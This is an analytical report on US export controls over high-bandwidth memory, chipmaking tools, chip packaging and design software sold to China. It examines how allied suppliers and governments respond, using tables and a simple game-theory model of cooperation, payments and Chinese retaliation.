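An HBM3E stack moves about 1,200 gigabytes a second and covers about 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 10 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, five times the threshold. An older HBM2 stack, with 256 gigabytes a second on 92 square millimetres, has a density of 2.8. A typical GDDR6 chip, the memory used in graphics cards, has a density of about 0.4. The threshold therefore separates HBM from other memory, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that every HBM stack then in production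 exceeded it. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

Suppose a Chinese AI chip designer that is not on the Entity List orders an HBM3E stack that SK Hynix makes in South Korea.

| Test | The stack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American origin | SK Hynix made it in South Korea | US law does not apply yet |
| De minimis | Little or no controlled American content | US law does not apply yet |
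| Foreign direct product rule: production | The plant uses essential American equipment | Meets the test |
| Foreign direct product rule: destination | SK Hynix knows that the buyer is in China | US law applies |
| Control list | Density of about 10, against a threshold of 2 | Needs a licence |
| Exemption for countries with their own controls | Available for chipmaking tools, not for HBM | Still needs a licence |
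| Licence exception for HBM | Available only below a density of 3.3 | Still needs a licence |
| Licensing policy | The buyer has its headquarters in China | Presumption of denial |

The same sale by Samsung or Micron would give the same result, though Micron's American-made stacks would fall under US law at the first test. The rule therefore covers the three leading suppliers without a separate South Korean control on HBM. Sellers had 29 days to comply, from 2 to 31 December 2024. Samsung probably lost more business than SK Hynix because it had more Chinese customers for HBM, while SK Hynix sold mainly to Nvidia.

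The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead presumes approval when the stack is going to a site in China that belongs to a company from outside China and the other embargoed countries. Its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* also exempts less dense stacks from licensing, but only for exporters based in the United States or a group of mostly allied countries. The exception lets a chip designer send HBM for packaging at an allied firm's plant in China, as long as the companies track the stacks and account for any that go missing.

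The HBM control also stops applying once a packaging plant joins the stack to a processor, and the rules for the whole chip then determine whether it can be sold to China. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, so since January 2026 Chinese buyers of licensed H200s have been able to obtain South Korean memory that SK Hynix could not have sold them directly.

BIS also tried to stop China from making its own HBM with American equipment. Its earlier definition of advanced DRAM depended on half-pitch, a measure of how closely a factory can pack lines on a chip. Manufacturers could use more compact memory cells or stack chips vertically without meeting that definition. The new definition covers DRAM with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, so it includes stacked memory. It limits what CXMT can buy for an advanced production line, but the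 company still prepared to make HBM3E.

### Which supplier states BIS exempted

The same package treated supplier states differently on chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries whose exports of this equipment are generally exempt from the new foreign direct product rules. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany are on the list, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not. BIS explained that the listed governments belong to the multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control key tools themselves.

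South Korea also belongs to the regimes, and chairs the Wassenaar plenary this year, so it was not left off the list for lack of membership. It was probably left off because it has toolmakers with Chinese customers but had not adopted controls like Japan's. Iceland and Luxembourg are on the list without such controls, but they have no comparable toolmakers that could replace American suppliers.

The licence requirement for selling a tool to a Chinese factory with a Footnote 5 designation depends on where the tool ships from and where the seller is headquartered.

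| Tool leaves from | Seller | Tools that need a US licence under the Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, the Netherlands, Germany or another listed country | Local firm | None |
| South Korea | Local firm | Those in 3B993, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | Local firm | Most chipmaking tools on the US control list |
| Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | Firm from a listed country, such as Japan | Those in 3B993 |
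| Any country | Firm with a Chinese parent company | At least those in 3B993 |

A Japanese toolmaker can therefore escape the rule by shipping from Japan, but it only partly escapes by shipping from a plant in Malaysia. As another concession to competition, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign firm can sell the factory an equivalent tool that needs no American licence. Refusing the sale would then mainly give the order to someone else.

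Like the licence exception of September 2024, these exemptions reward governments that adopt the American controls, but Washington writes the list and judges whether another country's controls are equivalent. Days after the package came out, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she worked with Japan, South Korea and Europe because "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from them.

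### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

South Korea could lose more than HBM sales under American rules. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. In 2020, SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian business from Intel for $9 billion, and it took control shortly before the October 2022 rules restricted American equipment for advanced factories in China. All three plants depend on American tools and parts, so those rules could have slowly shut them down.

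BIS gave the two companies a waiver that October. A year later it replaced the waiver with standing permission under the Validated End-User programme, which let them plan investment in the plants over several years. BIS said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole*, 2025).

The Trump administration withdrew the permission in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 2 September and effective from 31 December. In its announcement, the Bureau argued that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but did not intend to license capacity expansions or technology upgrades. South Korea's industry ministry replied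 that stable operation of the plants mattered to global chip supplies and that it would keep negotiating.

BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year. It estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, which excludes the time factories spend waiting for an answer. Washington eventually adopted a simpler system of annual licences. Reuters reported on 30 December that Samsung and SK Hynix had each received one to bring equipment into China during 2026 (*US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, The Star, 2025). TSMC's factory in Nanjing also received one. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) quotes a statement that TSMC's suppliers would not need individual licences.

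Annual licences limit the quantities that suppliers can ship, so the plants can keep running, but Washington can reduce what they receive at each yearly renegotiation. Samsung and SK Hynix responded by increasing spending on equipment for their Chinese flash plants through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They are upgrading existing lines, although BIS had said it did not intend to license upgrades. They may be buying equipment that needs no American licence, or BIS may define upgrades narrowly.

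The dispute over Dalian was about that definition. SK Hynix wanted American tools for an empty cleanroom, a dust-free production hall, that it had already built there. The company saw this as filling existing space, while Washington saw a possible expansion or upgrade (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). Solidigm, SK Hynix's American flash memory subsidiary, planned to use the extra revenue from Dalian to help pay for two plants in New York costing about $45 billion.

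Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report. Lutnick and Kessler were keen on the New York investment, but Kessler opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade production in China. SK Hynix also needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on investment in China, and the Treasury preferred to wait for Commerce. A separate licence to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027 was still under negotiation.

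Solidigm dropped the New York project on 4 December. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) describes the licensing delays as the background to the decision, though one source also blamed a weaker flash memory market. Two days later, Washington still had not granted the Dalian licences, according to Lee's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026). The US Trade Representative had proposed extra duties of up to 25 per cent on South Korean goods, partly because two companies held more than 70 per cent of the DRAM market.

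Flash memory stores data and cannot replace HBM beside an AI processor, so the Dalian decision by itself has little effect on the supply of AI chips. It matters more for South Korea's willingness to cooperate. South Korea has little reason to volunteer further controls when Washington can stop SK Hynix from selling HBM to China, limit its Chinese plants and threaten its exports to the United States without an agreement on what South Korea gets in return.

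### Packaging and the presumption about advanced chips

A contract manufacturer such as TSMC sees a customer's design but may not know who will use the finished chip, and a customer can lie, as TSMC found when dies it had made turned up in Huawei's AI processors. On 16 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturers, and firms had to comply by 31 January (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In a summary, BIS presented the rule as a response to requests for clearer due-diligence procedures.

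The rule applies to logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the chip, as FinFETs do. The chipmaker or packaging house must presume that such a chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or counts as authorised because of where it has its headquarters and has met BIS's application and reporting requirements.
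- The chipmaker packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging house on BIS's approved list confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS began with 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging firms. When a designer is authorised but not approved, the chipmaker has to collect information about it and report the sales to BIS. A Chinese designer can't easily use either category, so it usually has to rely on the transistor count.

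A firm can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the process by the area of the dies. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion take up about 330 square millimetres. Phone processors typically have fewer than 20 billion, which puts them below the limit. The H200 is far above it, with 80 billion. Some chips for other uses also exceed it. The Chinese carmaker Nio has announced a 5-nanometre driving chip with more than 50 billion transistors, which TSMC would have to treat as a data-centre chip under the presumption.

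Packaging is a sensible place for this check because a designer can split a large processor into several small dies that each look harmless at the factory. The packaging firm is the first to see how many dies go into one product and whether HBM sits beside them. BIS could therefore use packaging firms in Taiwan and elsewhere as inspectors without asking their governments to write a rule.

In a notice that February, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) confirmed that, from 31 January, chips under the presumption needed a licence for any destination, so a Chinese designer could not avoid the rule by asking TSMC to deliver to Singapore. But a packaging firm that gives a false count, or fails to check where the dies came from, can still let a restricted chip through. The rule also does not directly control a Chinese packaging house that works on dies from a Chinese factory.

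### Taiwan's own listing of Huawei and SMIC

In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added 601 names to its end-user list, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, as well as organisations in Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar. Taiwanese firms now need government approval to export controlled high-technology goods to any of them. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had found that no allied government had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip firms as the United States had.

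TSMC had already stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, so the listing probably had little immediate effect on its sales. The listing mattered more for smaller suppliers of chemicals, materials, parts and factory services, whose goods may contain too little American technology for Washington to control. It also made unauthorised exports an offence under Taiwan's own law, so local investigators can collect evidence and bring a case without relying on an American rule.

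Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC aligns it with US controls without a side agreement, since Taiwan published no commitment to Washington and kept the right to approve individual sales. Its list covers fewer buyers than the US Entity List, and Chinese firms not on it can still order goods that no other rule restricts. But Taiwan's approval requirement for Huawei and SMIC would remain even if the United States relaxed its own rules on them.

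### Forty days without design software

US authority over design software is straightforward. Even the German-owned Siemens EDA grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017, so its main software falls under US export law whether a customer gets it from Oregon or from a Siemens office in Germany.

BIS had already restricted some uses of the software. Under the December 2024 rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a customer will use the software to design an advanced chip for production in China or another embargoed country. The rule does not cover a Chinese company designing a chip for TSMC to make, though the packaging presumption may stop the company from receiving the finished chip. BIS also clarified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program, falls under the same control as the program. Renewing a key can therefore require a licence, and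 customers cannot stockpile software whose key expires.

On 23 May 2025 BIS went much further and began sending is-informed letters to the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, requiring licences for ordinary design software going to China. Synopsys told its staff to halt sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecast for the year. Siemens restricted Chinese customers' access to some of its software and technology. The German government had no formal part in the decision, although a German-owned company lost sales because of it.

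BIS lifted the requirement on 2 July, after 40 days, as part of the deal over rare earth magnets. Siemens restored access and resumed sales and support, while Synopsys and Cadence began reopening their systems to Chinese customers. The episode was too short to do much damage to Chinese chip design, because projects usually last a year or more and many customers still had valid keys. But it gave Chinese designers a strong reason to try domestic software, even for work that such software handles less well.

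Siemens is German, but that gave China no way around the letters. If Siemens moved development to Germany, new versions would probably remain under American law for years because they would build on American code. An agreement with Berlin would have added little control over existing products, but it might have made the July reversal harder, since Washington would have had to explain to another government why it was trading away a control both had adopted for security reasons.

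### Speed and reach against dependence

The American rules took effect much faster than anything that required negotiation.

| Control | Method | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, December 2024 | US rule applied to foreign firms | 29 days after issue |
| Packaging, January 2025 | US rule applied to foreign firms | 15 days after publication |
| Design software, May 2025 | Letters to suppliers | On receipt |
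| Korean plants, September 2025 | Withdrawal of US permission | 120 days after publication |
| Chipmaking tools, 2023 | Understanding with Japan and the Netherlands | 6 to 7 months after the January talks |
| EU list, 2026 | Wassenaar decision, then EU law | 11½ months after the plenary |

These rules also avoid most of the work of coordination. One agency writes the definition, names the buyers, sets the licensing policy and chooses the date, so the three HBM makers face the same control.

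In the earlier example, a layer that needs two governments, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding firm, has a 64 per cent chance of closing. If the American rule binds all three HBM makers and they comply, only Washington has to hold firm, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. But memory, packaging and design software then all depend on Washington, so one reversal there could open all three.

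In August 2025, a month after the design-software reversal, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease the HBM controls as part of a trade deal. If Washington had agreed, American law would no longer have stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from selling to most Chinese chip designers, and no published side agreement would have obliged Seoul to stop them. A separate South Korean control would partly protect against such a reversal, though Micron could still sell.

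The reach of American export rules also depends on foreign factories continuing to use American equipment. HBM makers look likely to keep using it for several years, because to stop they would have to replace every essential American machine, including testers, and prove that the new line performed as well as the old one. Suri considers it extremely challenging even for ASML to redesign its machines without American inputs, and ASML would have up to $8 billion of Chinese revenue at stake if the MATCH Act extended these rules to those machines.

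So far the South Korean firms seem to be moving towards American suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix are reportedly replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean, American and other alternatives in case US controls tighten (Chen 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*). They need American customers as well as American machines, so defying the controls would cost them more than losing sales in China.

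Satellites are a longer-running example of the incentive to design out American parts. After Congress put commercial satellites under stricter arms-export rules in the late 1990s, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of those controls, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American investigators later found that a US supplier had misclassified parts inside the satellites, and Thales Alenia gave up the product. European firms had a strong commercial reason to avoid American components but struggled to do so completely. Their attempt still took business from American suppliers for more than a decade.

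Allied governments object to losing control over their own companies even when they share Washington's concern about China. The 2024 exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands avoided a direct confrontation over tools, but South Korea and Taiwan were not exempted. Firms may also face conflicting orders. Suri reports that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a directive in 2026 authorising countermeasures against foreign laws that reach beyond their own borders. Samsung and SK Hynix could face Chinese penalties in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian for obeying an American rule that their own government never adopted.

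## Giving partners reasons not to break ranks

When a government blocks a Chinese order, its own firm loses the sale immediately. The security benefit comes later, goes to every ally, and may vanish if another state's firm takes the order. A simple game with two supplier states shows how payments, penalties and Chinese retaliation affect whether a government blocks the order.

### Two states and the same orders

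Suppose two states each have a toolmaker that could fill the same Chinese orders. The numbers here are invented, in billions of dollars a year, and measure gains and losses relative to both states selling. If both refuse to sell, each gains a security benefit B of 10 and loses sales R worth 6. If only one refuses, the Chinese factories buy from the other. The state that refused loses 6 and gains no security, while the other earns an extra G of 5 by backfilling the lost orders.

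| One state's choice | If the other refuses | If the other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | B − R = 4 | −R = −6 |
| Sell | G = 5 | 0 |

Each state does better by selling, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other refuses to sell, and 0 rather than −6 if the other sells. Both therefore sell and get 0, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if they both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever B lies between R and R + G, here between 6 and 11.

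If B is 12, refusing together gives each state 6, which is more than the 5 it could earn by backfilling. Each will then refuse if it is confident enough that the other will too. If p is the chance that the other state refuses, refusing is worth pB − R and selling is worth pG, so p must be at least R ÷ (B − G), or about 86 per cent. If B is below 6, neither state gains from the control even when both refuse, so better coordination won't help.

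Now add a side payment S for refusing, a penalty P for selling, and Chinese retaliation C against a state that refuses. Together they turn the lost sales into a net cost of refusing:

K = R + C − S − P

If K is below zero, a state refuses to sell whatever its partner does. If K is between zero and B − G, it refuses when the chance that its partner will also refuse is at least K ÷ (B − G). If K is between B − G and B, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if K is above B, both prefer to sell. With B at 10, R at 6 and G at 5, a state's choice depends on its partner when K is between 0 and 5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when K is between 5 and 10, and both prefer to sell when K is above 10.

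| Payment or penalty | Retaliation | Net cost K | What the states do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Both sell, though both would prefer to refuse together |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Each refuses if at least 80% sure of the other |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | Both sell, though both would prefer to refuse together |
| 0 | 5 | 11 | Both sell and prefer it that way |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | Each refuses regardless |

A payment of just over 1 makes cooperation possible, but only a payment of more than 6 makes it certain. Each unit of retaliation offsets one unit of payment.

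Payments and penalties affect a partner's choice in the same way, but the partner feels differently about it afterwards. In the case where retaliation is 5, a state loses 11 and gains 10 by refusing. A penalty of 7 would lower K to 4, so states that trusted each other would refuse, and each would end up 1 worse off than if nobody had asked them to. Such a government has good reason to resent the control even while it complies.

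Repeated dealings discourage cheating, because a state that cheats can expect its partner to stop cooperating afterwards. In the first example, a state that sells while its partner refuses gains 1 once (5 instead of 4) and then loses 4 in every later round. Cheating is worthwhile only for a government that cares very little about the future or expects to go undetected for a long time. CoCom's members knew a good deal about one another's sales, but the 2023 understanding is unpublished, so a partner would find it harder to tell cheating from a difference in interpretation.

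The game fits etching tools better than immersion lithography tools. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete directly in etching, so either could take much of the other's business. In immersion lithography, ASML has about 90 per cent of shipments and Nikon could not replace it quickly. The Netherlands would get most of the security benefit by refusing to sell, even alone, so its decision depends mainly on whether that benefit is worth the lost sales and the retaliation, and reassurance that Japan will follow does little to change it.

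### What refusing costs the firms

ASML's sales figures give the best estimate of R. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. China's share of total revenue, which includes servicing and upgrades, was 27 per cent in 2025, according to Benson and Linafelter's *New Momentum, Old Problems* for CSIS. In July 2026 ASML (2026) expected about 20 per cent for the year.

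China's share of ASML's sales is falling because the AI boom is increasing sales elsewhere, while sales to China are holding roughly steady. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives total sales of €32.7 billion, of which China's 27 per cent share was about €8.8 billion. For 2026 the company forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion, of which a 20 per cent share would be €8.6 billion to €9 billion.

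IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue usually cited. Even the larger figure overstates the company's loss, because ASML would not have to pay to build the machines it didn't sell. At its forecast gross margin of about 55 per cent, €8.8 billion of sales yields about €4.8 billion of gross profit. Other customers might also buy some of the machines. ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and was looking at raising capacity by 30 per cent in each of the next two years. A government's loss differs from the company's, since it includes tax revenue and jobs at suppliers.

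The other toolmakers depend on China at least as much. In their 2025 financial years, Lam Research and KLA each made about a third of their sales there and Applied Materials about 30 per cent. Tokyo Electron, whose year ended in March, made roughly 40 per cent. Japan therefore has more to lose than the Netherlands, relative to the size of each country's main toolmaker. American firms also sell a lot to China, and Washington has only partly restricted those sales.

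Memory is different because buyers are short of it. Benson and Linafelter cite forecasts that data centres will account for 70 per cent of all memory demand in 2026, and prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter. SK Hynix will soon find another buyer for any HBM it can't sell to China, so R for HBM is close to zero now. South Korea has more to fear from what Beijing or Washington might do to Korean plants in China and to Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales of ordinary memory there.

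### How China raises the cost

China's main means of pressure is its control of minerals. It announced licensing for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first rule on chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it added seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Exporters need a licence for each sale, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing system is still in force.

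A penalty that falls on every country alike does not affect a state's choice between refusing to sell to China and selling, because the state faces it either way. China's April 2025 licences apply to all destinations, so on paper they don't punish states for joining American controls. But officials decide each application separately and can approve one country's orders quickly while another's wait, so China can change how much pressure it puts on each country without announcing a new measure. Mariani notes that American users still complained of slow licences after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, although US officials maintained that Beijing was complying with its promises.

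The Nexperia dispute shows how far retaliation can spread. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, that makes cheap, simple chips for cars and other products. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and in September 2025 BIS extended the list to subsidiaries, which threatened Nexperia too. At the end of that month, the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 emergency law to take power over the company's main decisions. The government cited serious failings in how Nexperia was run, while Benson and Linafelter attribute the step partly to American pressure over the rule.

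Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. In November the United States suspended its rule, China began to allow some exports, and the Dutch minister suspended his order. The chips cost very little, but carmakers could not finish cars without them. Much of the damage fell on companies in countries that had taken no part in the decision, which gave their governments a reason to urge the Dutch to back down.

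Japan faced this kind of pressure earlier, in 2010, when China held back rare earth shipments during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then paid for new supplies from Australia and reduced its dependence on China. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. Japan went ahead with further controls anyway. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military users, but in response to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan, not chip controls.

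South Korea's clearest experience of Chinese retaliation came from a security dispute. In 2017 the retailer Lotte gave up land for an American missile-defence system, and Chinese authorities closed most of its supermarkets in China. In October 2025 China sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, then suspended the sanctions that November as part of a truce with Washington.

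Seoul has also faced the backfilling question with the roles reversed. In spring 2023, while China was investigating the American memory maker Micron, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling any gap. China restricted Micron's sales that May. A South Korean official said the decision was up to the companies. The game predicts this response from a state that would bear the cost of refusing and see little of the benefit.

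China has so far imposed formal sanctions mostly on Americans. Mariani counts 76 additions in 2025 to China's Unreliable Entity List, which restricts foreign firms' trade and investment in China, up from three in 2024. The 2025 additions were mainly American defence, drone and technology firms. The targets may change, because China issued supply-chain security regulations in April 2026 that bring its retaliatory powers together. IO+ reports that new Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If Beijing enforced these decrees against ASML or Samsung, C would apply to the firm directly, whatever its government had decided.

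Allied governments could reduce C by promising to respond together. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it respond jointly to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on market access. The EU has never used it, so Beijing has little evidence of how the member states would behave. The instrument covers coercion by any country outside the EU, which could include the United States.

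### American chips in Chinese data centres

The game treats B as fixed, but B depends on what the United States does. Refusing to sell tools protects less if China can buy finished AI chips from American companies. In the example where B is 12, each state refuses if it is sure the other will. If American chip sales gave China a quarter of the benefit that the tool controls were meant to deny it, B would fall to 9. That is below R + G, so the two states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma even though their own trade had not changed.

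The US government has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits. That July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

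President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that sales would be limited to half the volume sold in the United States and that the US government would receive up to 25 per cent of the revenue. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed his staff at BIS to approve sales faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) cites records, released by a House committee in November, showing that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips. By May 2026 BIS had approved about a quarter of them, including 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

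Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres, largely because Beijing held them back. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China began admitting some under its own import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

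Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The report also mentions about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. Even at $20,000 each, those would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales, so either Nvidia had not yet counted many of them as revenue or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

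The sales have probably not lowered B much yet, but they may have had a greater effect on trust. Washington was asking the Dutch government to end ASML's servicing in China, which is thought to earn the company less in a year than Nvidia earned from China in one quarter. The Dutch also had to judge American intentions by the licences, because Beijing, not Washington, was keeping the chips out.

The United States tightened its chip export controls again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply AI chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the data centres are. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts many shipments to American-owned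 buyers in those five countries, which gives competitors there another reason to suspect that the controls favour American business.

### The suspended subsidiaries rule

The US subsidiaries rule, which helped set off the Nexperia dispute, was in force for about six weeks. In October 2025 China announced its broadest rare earth controls so far, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule, both for a year. Mariani describes the American suspension as a response to the rare earth pressure.

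Both governments have since briefly extended the truce. On 9 November 2026 China postponed its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security delayed the subsidiaries rule to the same date. China's separate suspension of restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

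The Dutch government acted against a Chinese-owned company just as the American rule came in, and it faced the retaliation. Washington then traded the rule away in talks that did not include the Dutch. In the game, this is the outcome of −6, for the state that refuses while its partner sells. Washington also gave up its 40-day restriction on design software in return for rare earths. Allies could conclude from these cases that China can get American controls suspended by bargaining. If they do, they will put a lower p on Washington holding firm and ask for more before they join.

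Washington benefited from its concessions, since American factories needed the magnets and a longer stoppage could have weakened support for all the controls. But the truce protected the United States better than its allies. Allied firms still needed Chinese licences for the seven rare earths controlled in April 2025, and their governments were not part of the talks.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

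If ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, is right that tighter controls speed up Chinese toolmaking, allied governments would give up sales for a short-lived security benefit. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, seemed to suggest the opposite that same October, arguing that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Both claims could be true if Chinese toolmakers lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML.

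CNAS replies that imported tools and service visits already teach Chinese engineers, and this view has some support in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out.

In December 2025, even without a complete export ban, Beijing began requiring chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year waivers for their plants in China. Chinese lithography machines still meet only about 1 per cent of the country's needs, according to Benson and Linafelter. A complete ban would guarantee customers for these machines, which the purchasing rule has not yet done.

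EUV is the closest thing to a test, because China has never been able to buy a machine. Seven years after the Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse, no Chinese company makes chips with EUV at production scale. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light, though it had not yet made working chips. Former ASML engineers had helped build it, and the laboratory had obtained parts from older machines on second-hand markets. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

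The prototype partly supports both arguments. Being denied the machine gave China a reason to spend heavily on building one it would otherwise have bought, and foreign know-how then helped it make progress. But that know-how came mainly from people who had worked at ASML, not by the route CNAS describes. A Chinese technician who watches a service visit learns how to keep a machine accurate, and perhaps how to get more out of it, but not how to polish a Zeiss lens. Servicing therefore probably helps Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese toolmakers. Banning it could also backfire, since critics cited by IO+ expect that Chinese factories would then take apart and copy the machines they already have.

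The disagreement affects how large B has to be. Suppose that without a ban Chinese machines would replace ASML's in ten years, so a ban costs the Netherlands ten years of profits from China. If Dassen is right and the ban brings the replacement forward to year six, the security benefit lasts only six years, so each of those years must be worth about 1.7 times a year's lost profit. If CNAS is right and the ban delays the replacement to year fourteen, about 0.7 times is enough. Neither argument settles whether the control is worthwhile.

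Benson and Linafelter also argue that selling preserves leverage, since a supplier keeps it only while the customer depends on the supplier. The argument is strongest for spare parts and servicing, which a supplier can withhold later. It is weaker for machines that run for decades, since each sale also makes the customer less vulnerable to a future cut-off.

### What Washington has offered

The cheapest way to induce a partner to cooperate is to raise its estimate of B. American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence before the EUV licence lapsed, and this seems to have raised theirs. But ASML had only one EUV order from China at stake, and no rival could take it. Intelligence is less persuasive when the government that shared it later licenses advanced AI chips to China.

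Exemptions from American licensing, such as those for Japanese and Dutch chipmaking tools, are another inducement. They seem to work when they let a partner make a decision that Washington would otherwise make, since the Dutch accepted the offer to license ASML's older immersion machines themselves. But Washington gives up nothing by granting an exemption, and the partner gains no new revenue. If a partner's firms would be free to sell had the United States not claimed authority over them, its government may see the exemption as the removal of a penalty.

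Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the United States awarded about $6.6 billion to TSMC, $4.7 billion to Samsung and up to $458 million to SK Hynix for plants in the United States, not as compensation for lost Chinese sales. In return, the companies may not significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, but their governments remain free to decide their own export controls.

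The CHIPS and Science Act gave the State Department $500 million over five years to work with other countries on secure communications and chip supply chains. That is $100 million a year for all partners together, about 2 per cent of what ASML would lose if it gave up China. Neither Washington nor any allied government appears to have offered ASML or Tokyo Electron money to replace their Chinese sales.

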